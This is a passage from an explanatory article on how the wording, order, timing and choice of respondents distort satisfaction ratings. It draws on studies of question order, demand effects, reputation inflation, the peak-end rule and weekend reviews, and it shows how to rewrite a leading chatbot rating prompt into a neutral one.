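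A form can also make low ratings more work to give than high ones. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes Uber asking riders to explain any rating below five stars. These explanations can help the company learn what went wrong, but a rider in a hurry can avoid the question by giving five stars. The company would get a fairer score if it asked everyone for a comment or made the comment optional.

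### What people were asked just before

Earlier questions in a survey can influence answers to later ones by bringing something to mind. In a 1988 study, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but correlated at 0.66 when the dating question came first. The study became a standard example for Schwarz and Strack's view that people form judgements of their lives on the spot.

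A stronger correlation is not the same as a higher average. Let S be a person's satisfaction with one part of life, O their satisfaction with everything else, and w the weight they give to the first, so that their overall rating is

r = (1 − w)O + wS

If asking about S first raises w, overall ratings rise among people who are happy with that part of life and fall among people who are unhappy with it. The average overall rating changes by the increase in w multiplied by the average of S − O. A hotel could therefore raise its overall score by first asking about whatever its guests liked most. If guests rate the breakfast 9 and everything else 7, and asking about breakfast first raises w from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall rating goes from 7.2 to 7.6.

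The specific question can also have the opposite effect. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) reports three experiments on when a general answer moves towards the specific answer before it and when it moves away. One reason it can move away is that people interpret the questions as they would in ordinary conversation. A guest who has just described the breakfast may take "And how was your stay?" to mean the rest of the stay.

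All this would make question order a powerful tool if the original effects were as large as they seemed, but they probably weren't. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated a 1991 study by Schwarz, Strack and Mai, which had asked 100 people about their relationship and their life as a whole:

| Correlation between the two answers | Relationship first | Life first |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, 100 people | 0.67 | 0.32 |
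| Replication, 7,460 people | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Replication, 470 people who answered these questions before any other task | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The full replication found a small effect in the opposite direction from the original. The last row shows no effect, and it is the fairest comparison because, as in the original study, nothing came before the questions.

A 2005 meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi had already found that such effects were usually small. *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a post on Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, shows that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as we would expect if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. After a correction for this, the average effect was close to zero (p = 0.088). Schimmack is a committed critic of this research, and corrections of this kind are rough, so the analysis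 doesn't prove that there is no effect. But the large replication points the same way, as does *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, which found that what people discussed during an interview had only small effects on how they rated their lives at the end.

Small average effects may hide differences between groups. Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures* that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the best parts of their lives, particularly after rating each part separately. Japanese respondents tended to give more weight to the worst parts. If customers behave in the same way, asking guests about breakfast first might help a hotel in Chicago more than one in Osaka.

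One large order effect has held up very well. From January 2008, the polling company Gallup called 1,000 Americans a day and asked them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Because 2008 was an election year, Gallup asked questions about politics just before the ladder question. Deaton, in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, noticed that the average rating rose and fell at strange times. For example, it jumped on April 6, 2009, when nothing much had happened. A real improvement of that size would have required income per person to more than double.

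The questionnaire had changed. On January 6, 2009, Gallup had stopped asking a random half of its sample political questions. The half who still got them placed their lives about 0.6 rungs lower on the ladder. This is slightly less than the effect of losing a job, so three-quarters of the population would have to become unemployed to lower the national average as much. On April 6 Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal life. The gap shrank to less than 0.1 rungs, and disappeared in August when Gallup cut the political questions to one.

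In this case, reported satisfaction rose without any improvement in people's lives. In the uncorrected figures, Americans seemed to have more than recovered from the financial crisis by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. Deaton used people's later answers about their standard of living to estimate what they would have answered without the political questions. On the corrected figures, they had not fully recovered even by the end of 2010.

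The correction was difficult because the political questions also affected answers to questions other than the ladder. People who had answered them were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, even though about 16 other questions separated the two. Deaton found no significant effect on reports of smiling, enjoyment and happiness the day before, perhaps because people can remember whether they smiled yesterday without weighing up their whole life.

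Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the country's direction lowered life evaluations only among people who disapproved of that direction. This suggests that the question did more than bring politics to mind, since people who approved had also been thinking about politics. It also means that the size of the effect should change with the political mood. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) found the effect again in two samples, 4,500 online workers and a nationally representative group of 906 people. In the first sample, they tried three remedies that used extra questions or text to redirect people's attention, and only one reduced the effect. Gallup's success with a single extra question may therefore have been partly luck.

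The evidence suggests that asking about something people are angry or upset about can lower the rating they give straight afterwards. It no longer supports the broader claim that a question about one part of life routinely dominates people's judgement of the whole. These studies didn't cover products, but if a company asks about a recent price rise just before asking for an overall rating, and later drops the question about the price rise, its rating may well go up.

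### Naming the wanted answer

Some requests make it clear which answer the asker wants. A car dealer tells a buyer that "only a 10 counts", a driver mentions that his job depends on his star rating, or a shop offers a voucher for a good review. A message saying "we hope you had a wonderful stay" gives a subtler hint. All of these can produce a demand effect, as the hopeful receptionist did in the earlier hotel example.

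Because nobody can observe the answer a person would have given without any such pressure, economists have looked for ways to put limits on it. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, do this by adding pressure deliberately, in both directions. They tell some participants that they expect them to do more of something than they normally would, and others that they expect them to do less. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the average answers in these two groups. Two assumptions then give a range for the pressure-free answer r:

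r⁻ ≤ r ≤ r⁺

The first assumption is that people go along with the asker's wishes. The second is that any pressure in the ordinary wording is weaker than the pressure the researchers added.

The same method can check whether an apparent improvement is real. Suppose a company gives people an old and a new version of its app, and varies the hints for each:

| Average rating | Told that raters go lower | Told that raters go higher |
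|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| New version | 4.2 | 4.5 |

In the worst case, people could tell that the company was proud of the new version, so they gave it the higher of its two possible ratings and gave the old version the lower of its two. The real improvement is then the new version's lower figure minus the old version's higher one, or 0.1. At the other extreme, it is 4.5 − 3.9, or 0.6. In this invented example, the new version is better, but the company can't say by how much.

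De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks from economics, such as sharing money with a stranger, with about 19,000 participants online. They used a weak hint ("We expect that participants...") and a strong one ("You will do us a favor if you..."):

| Hint | Average gap between r⁺ and r⁻ | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.13 standard deviations | About 0 to 0.29 |
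| Strong | 0.6 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.06 |

They conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest, because most researchers reveal less about the result they expect than even the weak hint does. This is somewhat reassuring about the expectation experiments described earlier, though a glowing description of a chatbot may be a stronger hint than the usual instructions.

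The results are much less reassuring for customer ratings, where the strong hint is the relevant comparison. Its wording, "You will do us a favor", is almost exactly what a car dealer says when asking for a 10. If half of the 0.6 standard deviation effect comes from the upward request, and ratings have a standard deviation of one star, then asking for a favour would add about 0.3 stars. This estimate is rough because none of the 11 tasks was a satisfaction rating, and in most of them participants were deciding about money or effort. The effect on ratings could be larger because giving an extra star takes no money or effort, or smaller because customers who were already going to give five stars can't go higher.

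Unlike a plain request for a favour, "Only a 10 counts" also tells the customer how the company will read the answer. A customer who thinks the service was good, and would normally give it an 8, learns that the company treats an 8 as a failure. To tell the company that the service was good, they have to say 10. They may be honest in doing so, as the Germans who chose +2 instead of 5 or 6 were. But customers who thought the service was superb also say 10, so the company can no longer distinguish the two groups.

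An appeal on behalf of a worker gives the customer something to consider besides the quality of the service. If a driver's job really does depend on his ratings, a rider may reasonably decide that a slightly dirty car isn't a good enough reason to put that job at risk. The rating then reflects the rider's opinion of the punishment as well as the car, even though their opinion of the car hasn't changed.

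A voucher for a five-star review buys the rating. A voucher for any review, good or bad, may also discourage complaints, because a grateful customer may feel that complaining is a poor return for a gift. It also brings in people who would not otherwise have answered, which can raise or lower the average. To find out how much a reward changes the answers themselves, a company would have to ask all customers in the same words, giving some the reward before they rate and others the same reward as a surprise afterwards.

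Some organisations, including the one that runs the national survey of American hospital patients, forbid this kind of influence, but in most markets sellers can openly ask for top marks.

### When a low rating hurts someone

Raters can feel pressure to be generous, even when nobody asks them to, if they know a low rating will do harm. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied this in a large online labour market, where employers hire people for jobs such as programming or data entry and then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

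The workers may have become better, or the site may have become better at matching them with employers. To estimate how much of the rise this explains, Filippas and colleagues used the comments employers wrote alongside their stars. They trained a statistical model on early comments to predict the rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. If happier employers explained the whole rise, their comments should have become warmer and the predicted ratings should have risen as much as the real ones. The predicted ratings rose less than half as much. The rest of the increase was inflation, meaning that employers gave more stars for the same opinion. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

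This is rescaling by a whole market, and the evidence for it is better than in the dispute over national happiness because the comments are a second measure from the same people at the same time. The comments are also public, so employers may have become more polite in writing, in which case the true inflation was greater than the estimate.

For a while the site also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "definitely not" or "probably not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public during the same period. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% still gave at least four stars in public. Over the months when the site collected both ratings, private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly.

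After ten months, the site began publishing the private ratings in batches, so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which. Ratings began rising immediately, but the tone of written comments changed little. Since batching usually hid who gave each rating, fear of an angry reply alone should not have raised them. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage workers' prospects. The site made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, but the timing makes other explanations less likely.

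Kindness explains why ratings are high, but for them to keep rising, the harm done by a given rating has to grow. A 4 is a compliment when the average is 3 stars, but it is a warning to future employers when nearly everyone has a 5, so an employer who wants to avoid doing harm has to give a 5.

This can feed on itself. Suppose five employers would honestly give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars, an average of 3, but none is willing to rate below the current average. The first three now give 3, which raises the average to 3.6. In later rounds it rises to 3.96, then 4.18, and eventually 5. If the employers are willing to go half a star below the average, the rise stops at 3.75. The workers' performance doesn't change, so how far ratings inflate depends on how much harm raters are willing to do.

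Filippas and colleagues found that average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals. They suggest that inflation is worse where the rater deals with a person, and that ratings of products on Amazon or restaurants on Yelp are more spread out because they are less personal. By that reasoning, people should be quite willing to give a chatbot one star, because a low rating doesn't threaten its livelihood, though their willingness depends partly on whether they treat it as a person.

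### When a system asks for its own rating

A teacher who asks "How was my lesson?" will hear kinder answers than a colleague who asks on the teacher's behalf, because it is rude to criticize someone to their face. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested in 1999 whether people extend this courtesy to computers. In the first of their two studies, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance on the same computer, on paper, or on a different but identical computer. People gave more positive evaluations when they answered on the computer they had worked with.

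If the study had compared only the first computer with paper, people might have answered differently because they were typing. The second computer addresses this because it differed from the first only in not having done the work. Still, the study had only 30 people across three groups, and politeness is not the only possible explanation. People still sitting at the same machine may remember the session more vividly.

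In its record *Are People Polite to Computers?*, the replication-tracking project FORRT lists only one attempt to replicate the study, and that attempt failed. In it, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) used robots instead of desktop computers, so they tested the general idea rather than repeating the original experiment. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to please an interviewer they took for a human than one they took for a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz's comparison, *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also challenges the view that people behave the same way towards computers and humans. People may still be a little polite to computers, but these results make it unlikely that they are as polite to computers as to each other.

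Modern chatbots might receive more courtesy than a text-based computer did in 1999, because they chat fluently and often apologise or express enthusiasm. People have also had many more years to get used to machines that talk. Only an experiment could settle the matter, and none of the studies above used a large language model.

The nearest evidence comes from *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022), which studied a conversational agent at Amazon that asked users to rate it from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. The agent offered to tell users a story about a party, with questions that revealed their personality, such as whether they would have checked on a guest who looked sad. More agreeable people gave higher ratings. This may partly reflect courtesy, but agreeable people may also have had better conversations, and agreeableness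 and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings. Everyone gave their rating to the agent itself, so the study can't show whether they would have been harsher on a separate form.

A company could quite easily measure how much people soften their ratings depending on who asks. After ordinary conversations, it could randomly have the chatbot ask for the rating in its own voice, have the app ask on a plain form, or have an outside survey firm ask. If the wording, scale and timing were the same, the difference between the chatbot and app ratings would show how much people soften their answers for the chatbot. The difference between the app and survey firm ratings would show how much they soften them for the company. The company would also need to compare response rates, since a friendly chatbot may persuade more people to reply.

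### Rewriting a leading request

This request is invented, but each of its features would be easy to add to a real product. At the end of a conversation, a chatbot writes: "I loved helping you today! Your rating helps me keep improving. How great was your experience?" Five stars appear below, already filled in, with labels that run from "okay" to "amazing". If the user selects fewer than five, a box opens for them to explain what went wrong.

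A more neutral version would be worded "How well or badly did the assistant do what you asked?" and would appear on a form outside the conversation. The options would be "very badly", "badly", "neither well nor badly", "well" and "very well", with none preselected. Everyone would see the same optional comment box and a button to skip the question.

The chatbot no longer asks about itself. The evidence on politeness towards computers is weak, so this may make little difference, but it costs the company almost nothing. Removing "I loved helping you" also stops the chatbot from telling users that the conversation went well just before asking them whether it did.

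"Your rating helps me keep improving" should also be removed. It frames the rating as a favour to the chatbot, even though it sounds like a reason to be honest, and the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues suggest that people respond strongly to requests for a favour. If the company wants to explain why it is asking, it can say on the form that it uses both good and bad ratings to find problems.

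"How great" assumes that the experience was great, while "how well or badly" allows for both possibilities. The new question also asks about something more specific. A user may have had a pleasant experience with a chatbot that booked the wrong train, and the company needs to know about the mistake. The answer is still only the user's opinion, and they may not have noticed the mistake yet, but it is closer to whether they got what they wanted. If the company also cares about how pleasant the conversation was, it can ask about that afterwards in a separate question.

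The worst answer under the old labels was "okay", so unhappy users had no way to say they were unhappy. The new labels have two negative options, a middle one and two positive ones. Labelling every point in words also makes the stars less likely to change meaning as they did in the labour market, where people gradually came to treat a 4 as a complaint. "Well" can still become less informative if users come to believe that anything below "very well" counts as a failure, so the company shouldn't set its staff a target for the top answer and let customers know about it.

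When no rating is preselected, users who don't care leave no rating instead of a default five stars. If the comment box appears for every rating, a low rating takes no more effort than a high one. A skip button lets people in a hurry dismiss the form without picking the first answer they see.

The new form will probably produce lower scores, and a manager who sees them fall may conclude that the chatbot has gotten worse. The company can prevent this by showing the old request to a random half of users and the new one to the other half for a few weeks. Any gap between the two halves comes from the request, including any change in who answers it, and the company can allow for that gap when it compares this year's ratings with last year's. Gallup used a split sample in the same way to separate the effect of the political questions from the effect of the financial crisis.

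## When the rating is requested

Even if the wording stays the same, the timing of a rating request can change what people remember of the experience, what mood they are in when they answer, and which of them answer. The best-known evidence is about mood, which probably matters least of the three.

### How the experience ended

People seem to judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and to give little weight to how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule, and a simple version of it takes the average of the two moments. The rule implies that adding a few minutes of mild pain to the end of a painful experience should improve the memory of it, even though the total pain goes up.

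Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible instrument. For a random half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was uncomfortable, but less painful than most of what came before. Patients reported their pain every minute during the procedure and rated their total discomfort once the sedatives had worn off. All the pain and discomfort scores run from 0 to 10:

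| | Standard ending | Longer, milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain at the worst moment | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort, as remembered | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The rule fits these averages well. It predicts a score of (8.1 + 2.5) / 2, or 5.3, for the standard ending and 4.85 for the longer one, a gap of 0.45 compared with the real gap of 0.5. It explains less well why one patient remembered more discomfort than another. Average pain over the whole procedure correlated with the remembered score at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the ending. The correlation for the length of the procedure was only 0.10.

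The patients with the longer ending reported a better experience, but they did not suffer less in total. The extra minutes were added to the normal procedure, so these patients felt all the pain they would have felt anyway, followed by some more mild pain. Their average pain was slightly lower because the mild minutes at the end lowered the average while adding to the total, and because the group happened to report a little less pain in the first three minutes, before the doctors knew who would get the longer ending.

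The difference in return visits is less certain than the difference in memory. The unadjusted difference, 53% against 48%, could easily be chance. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the longer ending (confidence interval 2% to 96%). The gain was concentrated among patients otherwise unlikely to come back, of whom 43% returned after the longer ending and 32% after the standard one.

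If that result is real, the longer ending may have helped some patients, because a repeat examination can catch cancer early. The benefit would come from the later examination, not from a more comfortable procedure. The patients didn't know that anyone was trying to improve their memories of the procedure. Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge a tension between using the weaknesses of memory and respecting patients' autonomy.

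A company can use the same weakness without hurting anyone. Suppose a customer spends 40 minutes arguing with a phone company about a bill, and the agent ends the call by cheerfully fixing a small unrelated problem. A survey sent at that moment should get a better rating than the whole call deserves. The colonoscopy trial supports this only indirectly, because it changed the ending and had everyone give their rating at the same stage. It doesn't show how much the timing of the request changes the rating of the same experience.

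### The weather and the mood it brings

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports interviews with 84 people on sunny or rainy days. According to Simonsohn's *Rain & Happiness* (2015), a research assistant telephoned University of Illinois students either on the first two sunny days of spring after a long grey spell or on two days in a rainy period. She asked how satisfied they were with their lives and then what mood they were in. She began some calls by mentioning the weather in passing and others by saying that the study was about it. In the rest, she didn't mention it.

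Students reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer had drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore argue that people use their current mood as evidence of how their lives are going. Someone who feels gloomy concludes that their life is not going well, unless they realise that the rain may be causing the gloom.

The reported effect, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, is hard to believe. Simonsohn compares it with the gap in life satisfaction between people who got married in the past year and people who were widowed that year, which is about 1.5 points on the same scale. The study had only about 14 students in each of its six conditions (three ways of starting the call in two kinds of weather), and samples that small can easily produce a very large difference by chance.

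Simonsohn cites two much larger studies, an Australian one with 90,000 observations in which the effect was practically zero, and an American one with a million people that found no effect of daily weather. The American study also found no larger effect on unseasonable days, which counts against one possible defence of the original result, that the first sunny day of spring affects people much more than an average sunny day. In the 1983 data, the difference came from low ratings on the rainy days, which followed other rainy days, not from high ratings on the first sunny ones.

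In a large Canadian health survey, Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad (2017), in *The Impact of Daily Weather Conditions on Life Satisfaction*, found that an extra 6 mm of rain lowered life satisfaction by only about 0.01 on a five-point scale. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, describes a similarly small effect in China, where nearly 30,000 people reported higher life satisfaction on sunnier days.

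In 2017 Yap and colleagues published nine further tests of whether mood changes how people rate their lives. The effects were weak or absent, much as in the large weather studies.

Hotel reviews seem to be more sensitive. In *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, Brandes and Dover (2022) combined 12 years of bookings and reviews with weather records for guests' home addresses and their hotels. The data included 3 million bookings and 340,000 reviews, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Dover works. Guests wrote 6.5% more reviews on rainy days, and their ratings were 0.1 points lower. That drop is more than half the difference in average rating between four-star and five-star hotels in the same data.

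Brandes and Dover think that rain puts people in a worse mood and gives them more time to write. Rainy-day reviews were less positive, longer and more detailed, which fits this explanation. Rain may also bring in extra reviewers who were less happy with their stay. If the usual reviewers gave the same ratings in any weather, the extra ones would have to rate their stays about 1.6 points lower to account for the whole drop. That gap seems too large for this to be the full explanation, but it could be part of it. It might also help explain why the effect is bigger here than in the Canadian survey, where interviewers chose whom to contact and people did not decide when to write.

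Timing rating requests by the weather would raise ratings very little. If 30% of a hotel's reviews come on rainy days and the hotel could move them all to dry days, its average rating would rise by 0.03 points. Ratings of life as a whole would rise by about 0.01 points for each 6 mm of rain avoided.

A company that could tell each customer's mood, perhaps from the tone of their messages, might do somewhat better. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad point out that individual moods normally cancel out in a survey average. Moods would not cancel out if the company asked people only on their good days. But the weak results of Yap and colleagues suggest that the gain would be small, at least for ratings of life as a whole.

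### Requests at the weekend

*The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that weekend reviews averaged 0.04 stars lower than weekday reviews, based on almost 400 million reviews from 33 platforms. The share of five-star ratings was 3% lower in relative terms, so a platform with 50% five-star ratings on weekdays would have about 48.5% at weekends. The share of ratings with one to three stars was about 6% higher. Managers and employees of review sites had expected weekend ratings to be higher, as they should be if mood were the main influence, since people are generally happier at weekends.

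Ratings were lower at weekends on 26 of the 33 platforms, slightly higher on five, and not clearly different on two. The weekend drop was largest on kununu, a German employer-review site, at 0.33 stars, compared with 0.01 on Amazon.

Worse service at weekends can't explain most of the gap in ratings. A kettle or an employer is much the same on Saturday as on Friday. On nearly all the platforms with a gap, it remained when Bayerl and colleagues compared reviews of the same product or business. Clients of a German legal advice site rated weekday and weekend consultations almost identically, but they gave lower ratings when they wrote them at the weekend. Crowding made the gap a little larger for busy restaurants, but the gap also existed for businesses that were equally busy all week.

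German public holidays that differ by state offer a test of whether the day off itself affects ratings. Reformation Day, on October 31, is a holiday in the mainly Protestant states, and All Saints' Day, on November 1, is a holiday in the mainly Catholic ones. On each date, employer reviews were lower in the states that had the day off. They averaged 3.28 in the Protestant states and 3.52 in the Catholic ones on October 31, and 3.50 and 3.26 a day later.

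Bayerl and colleagues conclude that weekend ratings are lower mainly because different people write at weekends. They divided reviewers into those who had written only on weekdays (64%), only at weekends (17%) and on both (19%). The weekend-only group's ratings were 0.053 stars lower than the weekday-only group's. Reviewers who wrote on both also rated slightly lower at weekends, by 0.027 stars.

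This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the groups. Someone who has written only one review, on a Saturday, counts as a weekend reviewer even if they could just as well have written it on a Tuesday. Anything that makes people harsher at weekends therefore also widens the gap between the groups. If it makes everybody 0.027 stars harsher, differences between people account for only about half of the 0.053-star gap. When Bayerl and colleagues looked only at Amazon users with at least two reviews, the gap between the groups was 0.02 stars, the same as the difference between weekday and weekend ratings from people who wrote both.

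They also found that weekend reviewers used fewer words about friends, family and other people, used more words about sadness, and had fewer friends on Yelp and its Chinese counterpart, Dianping. They suggest that these reviewers are lonelier. The differences are very small, though. In the Amazon reviews, social words made up 6.16% of the text from weekend reviewers and 6.25% from weekday reviewers.

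A business can't stop people from writing on a Saturday, but it can avoid asking them to. Bayerl and colleagues carried out five studies of reviews that followed a request, and four of them compare averages directly:

| Request | Weekday average | Weekend average | Day chosen at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email asking for an employer review | 3.86 | 3.69 | No |
| Social media advert asking for an employer review | 3.59 | 3.42 | No |
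| Invitation to members of an online research panel | 4.12 | 4.07 | Yes |
| Email to users of a software review site | 8.03 | 7.61 | Yes |

The first two studies are large, with about 283,000 and 76,000 reviews, but they group reviews by the day people wrote them. The researchers didn't know when the emails went out, and people who responded at a weekend may already have differed from those who responded on weekdays. In the remaining study, clients of the legal advice site gave ratings 0.046 stars lower when their reminder came at a weekend. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the day of the reminder depended on the day of the consultation.

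The two randomised experiments avoid these problems but are too small. In one, Bayerl and colleagues invited 500 people from a research panel on a Wednesday and 500 on a Saturday to review a restaurant, a hotel and a piece of software. The 0.05-star difference between the days could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The difference in the shares of low and high ratings was closer to significance (p = 0.06). In the other, 12,500 emails for the software site produced only 70 reviews, so the difference of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale means very little (p = 0.41). That difference is also about three times as large as the gap in the site's ordinary reviews, which again suggests noise.

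Bayerl and colleagues' two experiments suggest, but don't establish, that weekend requests collect more negative reviews. The researchers say their studies demonstrate this effect, but they calculated that a proper test on the panel would have needed at least 30,000 reviews.

The panel experiment is better evidence that the day affects who responds than the comparison of weekday and weekend reviewers, because it assigned the invitations at random. On the Wednesday, 380 people gave usable answers, compared with 281 on the Saturday, a difference far too large to be chance. The Saturday respondents had also written fewer reviews before. They reported feeling slightly more cut off from others, but this difference was not significant.

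Moving rating requests from weekends to weekdays would hardly change a business's average, even if it closed the whole weekend gap. If reviews are spread evenly over the week, two-sevenths of them come at weekends, and raising those by 0.04 stars would add about 0.01 to the overall average. The gap on kununu is much wider, but people write only roughly 9% of reviews there at weekends, so closing it would add just 0.03 stars.

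Weekend reviews can affect a product's average more when it has few reviews. Bayerl and colleagues calculate that up to 6% of products with three or four reviews would gain at least half a star without the reviews from people who review only on weekends. But removing any review from so few can move the average a lot, so the 6% overstates the weekend's effect. The researchers don't report how many products would gain half a star if the same number of reviews were removed at random.

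They also suggest that platforms identify weekend reviewers from their past reviews and consider this when deciding whom to ask. That would go beyond timing. Every customer has the same chance to complain when a business sends its requests on Wednesdays, but not when it skips customers because they tend to complain.

### How long to wait

Companies also choose how many days after the experience to ask for a rating. Older research suggests that waiting could raise ratings. Bayerl and colleagues cite studies showing that bad memories fade faster than good ones, and that people review older experiences more positively. However, in ordinary review data, people choose when to write, so those who write late may have been more satisfied all along.

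Randomised reminders avoid this problem. In *When to Ask Customers for Feedback*, an article for the American Marketing Association, Jung, Ryu and colleagues describe two field experiments with more than 300,000 customers in South Korea. At a large online travel marketplace, they sent reminders 1, 5, 9 or 13 days after the trip or other purchase and compared each group with customers who got no reminder. They did the same at an online clothing marketplace, with different intervals.

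The timing mattered mainly for whether people wrote a review. Reminders made customers less likely to write one when they arrived sooner than customers would typically have written unprompted, and this effect was stronger among younger customers. Jung and colleagues think that people feel pressured by an early reminder and refuse in response. A simpler reason may also apply to clothes, since customers reminded on the day of delivery may not have tried them on yet.

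Timing had a negligible effect on the ratings and on the length and tone of the reviews. The only feature of the content that changed was how specific the reviews were, and Jung and colleagues report that later reminders can partly make up for the poorer quality of late reviews. A company that varies the delay by about a week should therefore expect to change the number and usefulness of its reviews, but not its average score.

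This result may not hold for products whose faults take time to appear. A new mattress can feel comfortable for a week and sag after a year, and a client may not discover a tax adviser's mistake until the authorities reply. If the company asks before then, customers may honestly give a rating they would later want to change. A guest can judge a hotel within thirteen days, but a buyer can learn little in that time about how long a washing machine will last.

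### Asking after a success

Software can time a request much more precisely than an email can, because it registers what the user has just done. A game can ask for a rating when the player wins a level, a language app when a learner completes a week of lessons, and a delivery app when the parcel arrives. All three effects of timing then favor a higher rating. The experience has just ended well, the user is probably in a good mood, and people who gave up earlier never see the request.

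Apple's rules for app developers allow this, and its advice encourages it. In 2017 Apple introduced a standard rating prompt for iPhone apps, which appears at most three times a year for each user of an app. Apple requires developers to use this prompt instead of designing their own, and forbids them to make people rate an app before using its features. It advises developers in its design guidelines to ask only after people have shown that they are engaged with the app, for example when they have completed a game level or a significant task. It also tells them not to ask when someone first opens the app or is in the middle of doing something, and to leave at least a week or two between requests.

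Most of this is courtesy, since a prompt that interrupts a task is annoying and a new user has nothing to rate yet. The standard prompt also prevents the slanted wording described in the previous section, because every app shows the same one. But timing is then the main thing developers control, and with only three prompts a year, they have good reason to save them for when users are likely to be pleased.

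In a hypothetical photo-editing app, 70 of every 100 attempts to edit a photo succeed. Users would give the app 4.6 stars just after a success and 2.5 just after a failure, so asking after every attempt would produce an average rating of 3.97. If the developer followed Apple's advice and asked only when someone had finished editing a photo, the average would be 4.6.

The score also stops responding to failures. If a faulty update causes half of all attempts to fail, the average over all attempts drops to 3.55, but the average after successes stays at 4.6. The developer would get fewer ratings, which might be a clue that something was wrong.

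Someone who has used an app for years probably rates it on their general opinion, not just the last thing that happened, so the moment of asking should matter less for them than it does in this example. People who never finish a task are a harder problem, because the score can't include their opinions if they never see the prompt. Steam's prompt after about three hours of play, which raised the share of positive reviews, has the same limitation, since many players who dislike a game will have stopped long before then.

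The developer can get a fairer score without interrupting anyone. The app could ask for a rating when a user gives up, just as it does after a success. Many people will close the app as soon as they give up, so it might have to wait until they next open it. It could then ask a random selection of returning users how their last attempt went, whether or not they finished it.

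## Who is asked and who answers

Suppose a company has 100 users, of whom 50 would give it five stars, 20 would give it three and 30 would give it one. Their average rating would be (50 × 5 + 20 × 3 + 30 × 1) / 100, or 3.4. The company asks 90% of the first group for a rating, 50% of the second and 10% of the third, and everyone it asks answers. It receives 45 fives, 10 threes and 3 ones, so it publishes an average of (225 + 30 + 3) / 58, or 4.45. The published average is more than a star too high, even though every rating is honest and nobody got better service.

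A low response rate alone would not have caused this. If the company had asked 10% of each group, it would have received 5 fives, 2 threes and 3 ones, which average 3.4.

Collecting more ratings would not help either. With a million users and the original percentages, the company would have 580,000 ratings, and they would still average 4.45, which is 1.05 stars too high. The ratings of all users have a standard deviation of 1.74 stars, so the average rating from just three users picked at random would typically be off by about the same amount (1.74 / √3, or about 1 star).

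The score is also 4.45 if the company asks everyone and the three groups answer at rates of 9%, 5% and 1%. So a company can truthfully say it asks every customer and still have a misleading score.

### Ratings from volunteers

Ratings on review sites often form a J shape, with many fives, fewer ones and even fewer ratings in between. One possible reason is *extremity bias*, the tendency of people with very good or very bad experiences to write reviews more often than people with middling ones. The shape alone doesn't prove this, because customers' experiences might really be that polarised. To find out, a researcher needs to know what customers who didn't write reviews thought.

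Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had this information for a group of more than 4,000 hotels. The group emailed its guests a satisfaction survey, in which they rated their stay from 1 to 10 in private. It also ran a website where guests could post public reviews. In 2014 it began to invite a random quarter of the people who completed the survey to post a review as well. The data cover 389,789 survey takers, and Karaman's estimates imply these chances that a guest would post:

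| Private rating out of 10 | Not invited | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without an invitation, guests who gave a 1 were more than six times as likely to post as guests who gave a 7, and more than twice as likely as guests who gave a 10. The invitation multiplied the chance of posting by about 160 for guests who gave a 7, 100 for a 10 and 40 for a 1, so it made the most difference, proportionally, to people with moderate experiences. These effects are unusually large, probably because the guests had just agreed to one request and found it easy to agree to another.

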